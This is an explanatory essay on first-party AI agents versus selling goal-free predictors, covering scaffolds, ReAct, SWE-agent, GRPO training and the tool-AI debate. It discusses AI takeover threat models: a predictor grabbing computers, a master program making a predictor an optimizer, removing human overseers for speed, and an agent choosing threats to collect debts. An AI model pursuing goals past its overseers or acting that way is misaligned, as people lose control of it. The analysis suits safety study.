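# Agency moving from customer scaffolds into model weights, and the case for selling goal-free predictors

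## Predictors, agents and scaffolds

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps to reach a goal and adjusts to what it observes on the way. For example, a language model asked about late-payment law returns a few paragraphs, while an agent given an overdue invoice looks up the account, writes to the customer and reports either that the customer has paid or why they haven't.

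Until about 2024, the companies that trained language models mostly sold text. Customers who wanted an agent wrote the program that turned the text into action. Since then, these companies have used reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks, and have sold finished agents themselves. OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser, and Codex, which writes software. Anthropic released Claude Code, which also writes software. These products are usually called first-party agents because the seller also trained the model.

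Under one AI safety proposal, a company would sell only goal-free predictors and leave all the acting to its customers. A goal-free predictor is a model trained to estimate what is true or likely and never rewarded for bringing about an outcome. Whether a company could still do this as agency moves from customer scaffolds into model weights depends on what an agent consists of and who supplies each part.

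### From base model to chat model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, describes how a program translates the prompt into a sequence of these numbers, runs the model to get more numbers, and translates those back into text. Engineers call this inference. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it (billions in a large model) that determine how it responds.

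In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model. A base model given the opening of a complaint letter continues the letter. If it is given a question, it may answer, or it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions also occur in its training text.

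Developers therefore tune the base model before most customers see it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. Developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are pairs of prompts and good responses written by people. They then tune it on preferences, using a score that approximates what human judges like and training the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Teaching a model to carry out a request, where a base model would just continue the text, is commonly called instruction tuning. In preference tuning, each exercise ends after a single scored response. Agentic reinforcement learning, the more recent stage, scores attempts that run over many steps with tools.

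Most business customers use the model through an application programming interface (API). Their own program sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, usually for a price per token. The customer doesn't have the model's weights unless the developer publishes them.

### One pass through a scaffold

To act, for example by collecting debts, a model needs tools that someone has set up. It uses them through tool calls. A tool call is a structured piece of output that names an operation and its inputs, such as "send email" with an address and a message. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Either the customer's code or an Anthropic server carries out the operation and returns the result. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the program that gives the model its instructions, runs its tool calls,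 returns the results and determines when to stop.

Suppose a small printing firm wants to collect 1,200 euros on an invoice that is a month overdue. Its programmer writes a scaffold with tools to look up an account in the ledger, search the firm's mailbox and send email. The first prompt contains the goal (get the invoice paid), house rules (stay polite, offer no discount without asking the owner) and a description of the tools. The model responds with a request to look up the customer's account. The scaffold runs the lookup, which shows that the invoice is unpaid and that a reminder went out two weeks ago. The scaffold then completes one pass by adding the request and the result to the history.

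The second pass starts from the longer history. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox for the customer's name, and the search finds a message from the customer's bookkeeper, who had asked for a copy of the invoice with her order number on it. Nobody at the printing firm had replied. On the third pass, the model outputs a request to email the bookkeeper a corrected copy, and the scaffold, if the programmer built it that way, holds the email until the owner approves it. Eventually the model produces a message to the owner with no tool call, which causes the scaffold to stop. The complete record of such an attempt, including its observations, reasoning, actions and results, is called a trajectory.

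No line of the firm's program mentions order numbers. The model produced the change of course once the history contained the bookkeeper's message. The scaffold still did a good deal, and real scaffolds do more. According to Bolin, Codex resends the accumulated history with every request, so the old prompt is the exact beginning of the new one. He adds that a single assignment can involve hundreds of tool calls. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one inference, so the scaffold must eventually replace the history with a shorter version. The Codex scaffold also gives the model instructions about which folders its commands may change and when to ask the user for permission. Whoever writes these parts influences what the agent does, even if the weights stay the same.

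### Pipeline and model-native agents

The printing firm could have built a more rigid program that sent a reminder on day 7, a firmer one on day 21 and a note to the owner on day 45, and used the model only for the wording. The programmer would then have chosen the sequence, and the bookkeeper's message would have gone unread.

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of research on agents, give formal definitions of the two designs. For an agent of the rigid kind, which they call pipeline-based, they write:

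a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

The letter a stands for the action the whole system takes, and π (pi) stands for a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in any situation. The subscript θ (theta) stands for the weights, so π_θ is the model's own behaviour, as determined by its weights. The function f_pipeline is everything people have built around the model to constrain and redirect that behaviour. In the dunning program, π_θ produces a draft letter, and f_pipeline determines that a letter goes out on day 21 and who receives it. Sang and colleagues include prompts in the pipeline along with program code. An instruction to reason in numbered steps before choosing a tool is therefore part of f_pipeline, because it shapes the output without changing the weights.

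Their second definition covers the model-native agent:

π_agent ≡ π_θ

The sign ≡ means "is identical to", so the agent's policy is the model's policy. In such a system, the developer has trained the weights to map a state directly to an action, with task success as the objective. The model has learned to plan, use tools and manage memory, all of which the pipeline used to do.

Real products lie between these two formulas. The invoice agent with three tools is close to the second, because nothing outside the model set the order in which it used the ledger, mailbox and email. But the programmer chose those tools and wrote the rule about discounts. The second formula also cannot cover execution, since another program must always run the tool calls. Sang and colleagues describe the capabilities as "progressively internalized" and expect scaffolding frameworks to remain important during a transitional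 period from 2025 to 2027. They also report that many people in industry still regard a working agent as 90% engineering and 10% intelligence.

Anthropic's tools illustrate the mixture. A customer can define a tool from scratch and run it, as the printing firm did with its ledger. For some common operations, such as editing files and running commands, the customer's program still runs the tool, but Anthropic publishes the request format and has trained Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use that exact format. According to Anthropic, Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent tools that customers define themselves. With web search, Anthropic's servers can run the whole loop of searching, reading and searching again before the customer's program receives anything. A single agent may use all three kinds of tool, and neither formula describes such an agent.

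The two definitions also combine who fixes the sequence of steps with what the developer trained the weights to do, though these can vary independently. A programmer can put a model heavily trained to take actions inside a rigid pipeline, or run a base model in a loose loop. The training is what matters for the proposal to sell predictors, so a pipeline agent counts as built on a goal-free predictor only if the model inside it is one.

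### Three components of agency

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, who would like advanced AI to have less agency, analyze agency differently. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), they break it into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and treat each as a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. Bengio and colleagues mention a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. The invoice agent has modest affordances, and access to the firm's bank account would expand them. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness is harder to define, but in their account a system has it when it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only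 to match its probabilities to the data has no such preference, but it acquires a preference if developers give one class double weight.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three components to pose the dangers that worry them, above all an irreversible loss of human control, and that removing any one would eliminate most of that risk. This works only if the builder can remove a component and keep it out, and their discussion of language models shows why that is difficult for goals. A model trained purely to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, they write, but instruction tuning and training on human feedback typically make it so. Even if the model is left untuned and its weights have no goals, a scaffold can make the whole system goal-directed by stating a goal in the prompt and treating the output as what a person with that goal would do next.

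A base model is a rough example of a goal-free predictor because it continues text written by people, who have goals, and so it imitates agents. It estimates what somebody would write, which often differs from what is true. Bengio and colleagues aim for a purer predictor with Scientist AI, a proposed system that would return probabilities for answers and take no other action.

In the printing firm's agent, the intelligence comes mostly from the weights and the affordances mostly from the scaffold. Goal-directedness can come from either, and most of the disagreement about selling predictors is about this component.

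### The case for selling answers

Under the proposal, the printing firm would buy probability estimates from a predictor. The firm's program would request the probability that the customer pays within two weeks if the firm sends another reminder, if the owner telephones, or if the firm sends a corrected invoice. It would then carry out the option with the highest probability. The goal of getting paid would be in the line of the firm's own code that selects that option, not in the predictor.

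Bengio and colleagues describe nearly the same arrangement, but list it among the hazards. They warn that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and executing the answers through a scaffold, and they want guardrails against this. They intend Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, check the actions that other AI systems propose and support work on safer AI. The commercial proposal involves a use that they regard with suspicion, so it needs its own argument.

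That argument rests on three premises. The division is a reconstruction, and Bengio and colleagues do not put the matter in these terms.

The *usefulness premise* is that customers can build good enough agents around a goal-free predictor, judged against the agents that other companies sell. This could fail even if every probability were accurate, because somebody still has to come up with the options. Chasing an invoice looks like a favourable case, since the options are few and each makes a clear question. In the loop described earlier, though, the decisive step was a mailbox search that the programmer had not planned, and a program that only ranks listed actions would have missed it. The customer could also ask the predictor what an experienced debt collector would try next, but that would mean more questions and more waiting.

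The *safety premise* is that an agent built around a goal-free predictor is safer than one whose model was trained to act. In its favour, the firm's owner can read the goal in the code and change it, which nobody can do with a preference stored in billions of weights. However, a program that picks the action with the highest predicted probability of payment is still pursuing a goal. If threatening the bookkeeper is the most likely way to get paid, an accurate predictor will show this, and the program will send the threat unless its author also made it check whether the letter is lawful and whether the customer will order again. Which agent is safer depends on whether training a model to act adds dangers beyond those of a badly chosen goal.

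The *responsibility premise* combines a factual claim, that whoever builds the scaffold sets the goal, with a claim about blame, that the builder is responsible for the resulting actions. If the weights already have preferences from training, the builder sets only part of the goal, and it is less clear that the builder should take all the blame.

The market has not settled the first premise, because it has never tested a goal-free predictor in the full sense. Customers spent years building agents before the developers began to sell their own, but they mostly built on chat models that the developers had already tuned on demonstrations and human preferences. According to Bengio and colleagues, these models were already goal-directed to some degree.

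The nearest thing to a market test of goal-free predictors was the sale of base models. OpenAI sold access to the base versions of GPT-3, its 2020 model, through its API. It later announced that it would replace them on 4 January 2024 and had no plans for further public models on the older interface they used. One replacement was *davinci-002*, priced at two dollars per million tokens. It was not trained to follow instructions and did not support tool calls. OpenAI advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead, and has since marked *davinci-002* as deprecated. Customers who took that advice were turning down a weak system for continuing documents, and did not have the option of a strong one that answered questions with reliable probabilities.

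## Tool AI and the first customer-built agents, 2011 to 2024

The debate over whether to build AI that answers questions or AI that acts began well before language models could do either well. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was evaluating the work of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with keeping future AI under control. He discussed his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued the institute's work, first by phone and then over six weeks of email. The record of their exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains an early design for what Karnofsky later called tool AI.

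### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, the program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He thought that a vastly more capable program could work the same way, and sketched it in a few lines of pseudocode. In symbols, the program finds

a* = argmax over a in A of U(P(a, D))

A is the list of possible actions, and D is a fixed body of data. P is a prediction function that estimates the outcome of action a, and U scores that outcome by what the user asked for. The program tries every action and keeps the one with the highest score, a*. Karnofsky's last line was a command to report a* and its predicted consequences. Replacing it with a command to execute a* would make the program an agent, without changing any earlier line.

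Holden Karnofsky made the argument publicly in 2012, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his complaint that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. He argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, and that a program that only calculates and displays results has no motive to trick anyone. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to take this form by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, disagreed. According to the summary in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, he replied that a tool AI would be far from trivial to build and was not the obvious way to develop AGI.

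If the printing firm bought a goal-free predictor to help collect invoices, the AI company would supply only P, and the firm would write U, the search, and the last line, which is the command to execute.

Tallinn had seen this possibility in 2011. He called the arrangement unstable because anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to the predictor and turn the pair into a powerful optimizer. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. When he asked whether such an extension would be easy, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Karnofsky also agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, since it would help users get whatever they wanted. But he worried more about a person using it to seize power than about a runaway program. He thought people would not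 connect it to something that acts until they were very confident that this was safe.

They also disagreed about P. Tallinn asked what a very powerful predictor would do with a very hard question, given that it might answer better if it first took over more computers. Karnofsky saw no such risk in a calculation, and pointed out that computers already evaluate complicated formulas on large amounts of data without interfering with the world. At the end, Tallinn put the chance of Karnofsky's whole scenario below 10%, and probably below 1%. In that scenario, the first AGI is a tool, it has no side effects, and nobody uses it to create another kind of AGI.

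The commercial proposal makes Tallinn's master program the normal use of the product, so even a harmless P would not settle the safety premise.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about the risks, and that the tool-agent distinction was a good candidate for one. He gave up that guess as he got to know the field. After 2016 he no longer counted the experts' silence, which had been weak evidence, in favor of tool AI. His argument about separating calculation from execution does not depend on that evidence.

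### Gwern's two replies

The independent writer Gwern made the most detailed case against tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expects agents to outcompete tool AIs economically and to be more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from what people want. A driver wants to be at the destination, and directions still leave somebody to do the driving. A business that lets its program act will therefore tend to beat one that stops to read the program's advice, and its advantage grows as programs improve. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If human approval takes a fraction h of the total time, and the machine doing the rest becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

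S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, so h is 0.5. A machine that is 10 times faster makes the whole process 1.8 times faster, and one that is 100 times faster makes it 1.98 times faster. The speedup can never reach 2, because the overseer's half of the delay remains. A competitor who removes the overseer does not face this limit. Tallinn had described the same pressure in 2011, when he predicted that groups with rival tools would try to minimise the time each tool spent waiting for a person.

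Gwern adds that people can make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, by his account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

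Amdahl's law is a strong argument against Karnofsky's display, because a person has to read it. The argument is much weaker against a goal-free predictor inside a customer's program, which can query the predictor, pick the best option and carry it out without waiting for a person. Querying still takes time, however, and it becomes the slow step if the program must query the predictor about 50 possible letters before sending one, while a rival's agent simply writes the letter.

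Gwern's second argument is that the ability to choose actions makes a system better at inference, which is the tool's intended job. A system that picks its own data can learn more from less of it. Suppose customers pay late whenever an invoice exceeds some unknown size, and the printing firm wants to locate that size to within a thousandth of the range. If it looks up past invoices at random, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it can choose each invoice, it can pick one in the middle of the remaining range, halving that range each time, and it needs only ten. In general, the number of examples needed falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε (epsilon) is the acceptable error. This example is unusually tidy, and gains on messy problems are smaller.

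He also points to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, reached positions that no human game contained, and became better than any person. A system that learns only from records of experts sees few of the situations that experts avoid, so it may go badly wrong outside routine use. This also counts against the safety of predictors, because the printing firm's program would query its predictor about letters that no sensible debt collector has ever sent.

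Much of Gwern's evidence, however, depends on defining "action" very broadly. He includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network concentrates on some parts of its input, and methods that let a network compute for longer on hard problems. A developer can build both into a model trained only to predict accurately. Such a model selects what to compute, but its training doesn't reward it for changing the world. Choosing training data is similar, because the developer can do it and then sell a predictor that makes no such choices. Go is different because AlphaGo improved by making moves and being rewarded for wins. A company that refuses to train a model this way gives up any abilities that only this kind of training can teach.

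Gwern also gives a short proof, which he calls trivial, that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can behave as a tool by taking no action except communication. The set of things an agent can do therefore contains everything a tool can do, and the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in a smaller set that it contains:

max over agent behaviours of V ≥ max over tool behaviours of V

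V is the value of the result. Gwern's proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and that it look far enough ahead for exploration to pay off. The proof holds under those conditions, but it concerns only capability. Because the larger set of behaviours includes the smaller one, its worst behaviour is at least as bad. Having the option to only give advice therefore doesn't make an agent safer. The proof also doesn't establish how large the gap in capability is. Gwern acknowledges that the two sides could be equal, and a customer might accept a small loss of performance for a system that is easier to control.

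### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, took a different view in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). He accepts that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that a human need not approve every step. But he argues that most of their intelligence comes from the pretrained next-token predictor, which he compares to a forklift. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation for a model such as GPT-3.5 went into this predictor. A light adapter then turns it into a chatbot or, with more layers around it, something like a stock-trading agent.

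The reasoning depends on prediction giving a model more feedback than acting does. A page of 500 tokens gives a predictor 500 predictions to check, all from a file that already exists. An agent that works on a task for an hour and then passes or fails gets a single score. Barak argues that nobody can run trillions of training updates if the model has to act and wait for a reward each time. If intelligence grows with training computation, as he assumes, most of it must come from prediction on static data.

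Gwern's economic argument also applies to the adapter. If a predictor does nearly all of the work on a task and needs only a thin adapter to become an agent, the adapter is cheap to build, and buyers who want finished tasks will add it. Barak's position allows for this, and the proposal to sell predictors depends on customers doing it.

His percentage describes models of 2023, and it measures only how much computation each stage of training used, not how much each stage affects behaviour. A stage that uses a thousandth of the computation can still determine whether a model continues a complaint letter or answers it. The proposal works only if a customer can write the thin layer in a scaffold, without changing the weights. From late 2022, programmers were finding out how much they could do that way.

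### ReAct and AutoGPT

The loop that most of them copied came from researchers at Princeton and Google. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, started from the observation that language models could reason in text and could also produce actions, but that researchers had mostly studied the two separately. In their design, the model has the usual set of actions A and, in addition, the whole space of language L:

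Â = A ∪ L

The sign ∪ means "together with". An action from A, such as a search, changes something outside the model or returns an observation. An item from L is a thought, which has no outside effect, but the scaffold adds it to the history, so it influences what the model produces next. For example, the model might write that it has found the pepper shaker and now needs to look for a drawer, then output the command to walk to the drawer.

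Yao and colleagues did this without changing any weights. They prompted Google's PaLM-540B with one to six worked examples, each a record of a person's thoughts, actions and observations on a similar task. As a base model, PaLM was closer to a goal-free predictor than the chat models that customers mostly used later.

On ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, the best of six ReAct prompts completed 71% of 134 games, and the six averaged 57%. With the thoughts removed from the same examples, the best result was 45%. An earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories per task type reached 37%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, ReAct bought a fully suitable product for 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 28.7% for a system trained by imitation and reinforcement learning. Human experts succeeded on 59.6%.

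These comparisons keep the loop and remove the thoughts, because a model with no loop can't play the game. HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, allows a comparison with the bare model. ReAct, which could search Wikipedia, scored 27.4%. The same model with no tools scored 28.7% when it answered directly and 29.4% when it reasoned first. The loop did help on Fever, where the model has to judge whether a claim is true. ReAct scored 60.9% on it, compared with 56.3% for reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA failures and found that invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of those with ReAct. But ReAct made more reasoning errors and often repeated the same thought and action.

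This is encouraging early evidence for the usefulness premise, because a model trained only to predict text, inside a scaffold that an outsider could write in an afternoon, beat systems trained specifically to act. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the task at hand, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. It also reports that small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected performance. If the paper is right, the person who wrote the prompt supplied part of the skill, and a customer would need new examples for each new kind of job.

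AutoGPT brought the idea to a much larger public. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released it as free software in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user typed in a name, a role and a few goals, such as researching a market and writing a report on it. The program then repeatedly prompted the model for its reasoning, a plan, criticism of the plan and a next command, such as a web search or a change to a file. By default the user had to approve each command, but a "continuous mode" removed that step. Users soon reported that the program got stuck in loops and ran up bills without finishing. Richards released it without a controlled experiment, so the evidence on how well it worked is mostly anecdotal. AutoGPT does show that a small program built around somebody else's model was easy to write and that a great many people wanted one, as Tallinn and Gwern had expected.

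### SWE-agent

In May 2024, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) carefully measured what a scaffold could add by keeping the model fixed and redesigning the tools around it. The paper used SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. For each problem, the agent receives a project's code and a description of something to fix, and it succeeds if the corrected code passes the project's tests.

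Programmers had usually connected models to the standard command line that people use. Yang and colleagues replaced it with an "agent-computer interface", a small set of commands designed for a language model. One command opens a file and displays up to 100 lines at a time. A search returns at most 50 results, and if there are more, the scaffold displays only a message suggesting a narrower search. An editing command replaces a range of lines and immediately displays the result. Before accepting an edit, the scaffold runs a linter, a program that detects errors such as a missing bracket. If the linter finds a serious error, the scaffold discards the edit and prompts the model for another. The scaffold also keeps the history small by shortening all but the last five observations to one line each.

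With GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the full benchmark. The same model solved 1.31% when a search program selected relevant files and the model had to write the fix in one go. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems, Yang and colleagues also tested the ordinary command line:

| GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite | Problems solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
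| One attempt, no interaction | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Command line, no worked example | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Command line with a worked example | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

Letting the model act and see results accounts for a large part of the gain, and the better interface scores seven percentage points higher than the command line with a worked example. Removing the linter lowered the score to 15.0%, and removing the editing command lowered it to 10.3%. A search tool that displayed results one at a time, as many programs for people do, did worse than having no special search tool (12.0% against 15.7%), because the model went through every result until it had used up its budget.

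Someone without access to the model's weights had thus raised its score several times over. This supports the idea that customers can contribute a great deal, though GPT-4 Turbo was a chat model, not a goal-free predictor. The scaffold also needed a strong model. Yang and colleagues tried several others, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, and found that they performed poorly as agents, in many cases because their context windows were too small.

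These scores are now out of date. Attention moved to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human programmers had checked, and models improved until that test stopped being informative too. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The 2024 figures are still useful for comparing scaffolds around one model, but newer tests are needed to show whether scaffolds make as much difference to models trained to act.

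### Why long tasks failed

SWE-agent's successful runs were short, with a median of 12 steps. Its failures averaged 21. Most jobs that a business would like to hand over take longer, and a simple calculation suggests why agents of this period had trouble with them. If a task needs n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, the chance that it gets all of them right is

P(success) = pⁿ

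An agent that is 95% reliable at each step completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable completes it 82% of the time. The length of task it can complete half the time rises from about 13 steps to nearly 70. A small difference in reliability, which a user might not notice in a single answer, therefore determines whether an agent is useful for long tasks.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake on step 4 makes a mistake on step 5 no more likely. It also assumes that the agent can't recover, so that one error ruins the task. Yang and colleagues' data bear on both assumptions. When SWE-agent tried to edit a file, it eventually produced an acceptable edit 90.5% of the time. After one failed attempt, it eventually succeeded only 57.2% of the time. If errors were independent, the earlier failure should have made little difference. One likely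 reason is that some edits were harder than others. Another is that the failed attempt stayed in the history, where it could lead the model to make similar errors.

But the agent still recovered 57.2% of the time. If a scaffold catches an error and the agent repairs it with probability r, the reliability of each step becomes p + (1 − p)r. With p at 95% and r at 57.2%, each step is 97.9% reliable, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to about 65%. This is only an illustration, since it uses a recovery rate from file editing and assumes that the scaffold catches every error. A linter catches a missing bracket but not tidy code that fixes the wrong thing, and in the printing firm's case no program would catch a polite email to the wrong bookkeeper.

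Compounding errors also explained only some of the failures. Yang and colleagues used a language model to sort SWE-agent's failures on the 300 problems into categories. A series of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of them, and solutions that did not fix the problem or fixed it too narrowly accounted for 52.0%. The researchers suspected that a larger budget would help little, because successful runs mostly ended early and the others kept going without getting closer to a solution.

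### What builders and developers concluded

By late 2024, people who built scaffolds had learned to give a model a few simple commands, keep its history short, check its work automatically and avoid very long tasks. Customers could do all of this themselves, but the remaining errors came largely from the model's choices, which they had few ways to improve if they could not change the weights.

Yao and colleagues had already found that ReAct prompting became the worst of the four methods they compared on HotpotQA when they switched to smaller models. After they fine-tuned those models on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories, ReAct became the best. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights outperformed every prompting method on a model with 62 billion. The researchers named more training data and reinforcement learning as the next steps.

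Developers and researchers took those steps in roughly that order, according to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026). Prompting a frozen model was flexible, but it was slow, used a lot of tokens, and remained brittle over long sequences of actions. In 2023 and 2024 many groups therefore trained models on examples of correct tool use, which put the skill in the weights so that the prompt no longer had to teach it. But a model that has only seen good examples gets little practice at exploring or at recovering from its own mistakes. From 2024, Hu and colleagues write, research increasingly turned to reinforcement learning, which provides that practice.

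Training models to act was a reasonable response to the failures that builders were seeing, but it moved away from goal-free prediction. Training on examples of tool use still resembles prediction, since the model learns to continue a record of what a competent agent did, but rewarding a model for completing the task gives it a goal. In the experiments of these years, training on trajectories did better than prompting, but the experiments did not include an equally strong goal-free predictor with a customer's program choosing the actions.

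## Reinforcement learning on whole tasks, 2024 to 2026

Fine-tuning on successful trajectories had improved agents by 2024, but somebody had to produce the trajectories. People keep the results of long jobs much more often than a record of how they did them. The printing firm's books show the invoice and the date of payment, but not which messages the clerk searched, what she concluded or which letter she drafted and threw away. Sang and colleagues call this a shortage of procedural data. Text on the web contains many questions and answers but few complete accounts of the work in between. Hiring people to write such accounts is expensive, and often impractical for a task like a research report. A model can write them instead, but its ability limits what another model can learn from them.

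Checking a result often takes far less effort than recording the work. A program can test software in seconds, or compare an answer with the known one. Reinforcement learning needs only a task and a check of this kind, because the model produces the attempts itself. The trained model can also outperform its teacher. *Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, applied reinforcement learning to a 4-billion-weight computer-use agent. With only about 2,600 training tasks, the agent did better than its teacher, a model with 235 billion weights.

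Sang and colleagues add that an agent that acts and sees the result learns what its action causes, while a log of past behaviour shows what people tend to do. This matters for the proposal to sell predictors. Firms send second reminders mostly to customers who pay badly, so second reminders are correlated with non-payment in old records. A predictor that only reproduced this pattern would lead the printing firm's program to stop sending reminders. A developer could correct this without giving the predictor a goal, for instance by sending reminders to randomly chosen customers, recording who pays, and training the model purely to predict the outcome, but somebody would still have to act to collect the data.

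Many jobs have no quick, automatic check. People judge a research report by qualities such as insight, which are hard to turn into a reward. Debt collection has a clear result, but a developer can't wait weeks for thousands of real customers to pay, so the developer would have to simulate the customers. The published recipes concentrate on software, search and simulated services, where a program can check the result quickly.

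### One training round

Pretraining and agentic reinforcement learning optimise different quantities. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights θ to maximise

Σ log π_θ(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the next token in a recorded text and x_<t is everything before it. In reinforcement learning, the developer maximises

J(θ) = E_{τ ∼ π_θ}[R(τ)]

Here τ (tau) is a trajectory, R(τ) is its reward, and E is the average over the trajectories that the model produces. The text in the first formula already exists, so the model's outputs cannot change it. In the second, the score depends on the effects of the model's actions, and the definition of a goal-free predictor rules out that dependence.

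Suppose a developer wants to train a model to collect debts. It builds a simulated office with a ledger, a mailbox and a second language model that plays a customer's bookkeeper. The model's task is to get a 1,200-euro invoice paid. A program gives a reward of 1 if the ledger shows the payment at the end and 0 if it doesn't. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the result.

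The developer then starts the model four times from the same state. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In one attempt, the model searches the mailbox, finds the bookkeeper's request and sends a corrected invoice, and the simulated bookkeeper pays. In the other three, it sends another reminder and receives no payment.

Real environments take a lot of work to build. For *GLM-5* (2026), a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University in China, the developers collected real requests for changes to software and the changes that programmers made in response. An automated system installed each project and identified the tests that failed before the change and passed afterwards, as well as those that passed both times. A successful attempt has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The developers built more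 than 10,000 such environments in nine programming languages. They also generated search questions and discarded any that a model without tools could answer in at least one of eight tries.

Once the attempts have scores, the training program converts them into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, give the usual formula:

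A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the rewards in the group. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method usually needed a second network to estimate how well the model was likely to do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. Developers also vary the formula. GLM-5's agent training left out the division, so one of these four attempts would get +0.75 and the other three would each get −0.25.

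Finally, the program changes the weights. Leaving out some refinements, it moves them in the direction

Σ_i A_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i)

where y_i stands for the tokens that the model wrote in attempt i. The expression ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i) is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the probability of those tokens. A positive advantage therefore makes them more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

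Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. Comparing attempts within the group corrects for some of this. If all four attempts began by looking up the account, that request gets an advantage of +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which cancel out when the attempts are equally long. Only the successful attempt contained a mailbox search, so the search becomes more probable. If that attempt also included a pointless second look at the ledger, that becomes more probable too, and such errors average out only over many groups.

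Four attempts are weak evidence, so the program usually limits how much one update can change the model. In GLM-5's training on reasoning problems, the developers set limits of 0.8 and 1.28 on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the model had given a token a probability of 10%, the update would stop raising it at 12.8% or lowering it at 8%.

The trajectory also contains text that the model did not write, such as the ledger entry and the bookkeeper's message. Developers normally leave this text out of the update, as GLM-5's developers did. Otherwise a successful attempt would train the model to write bookkeepers' messages itself instead of requesting them from the mailbox. A developer of a goal-free predictor could do nearly the reverse with the same trajectory, training the model to predict the ledger entry and the bookkeeper's message from what the agent had done so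 far, but not to predict the agent's own choices.

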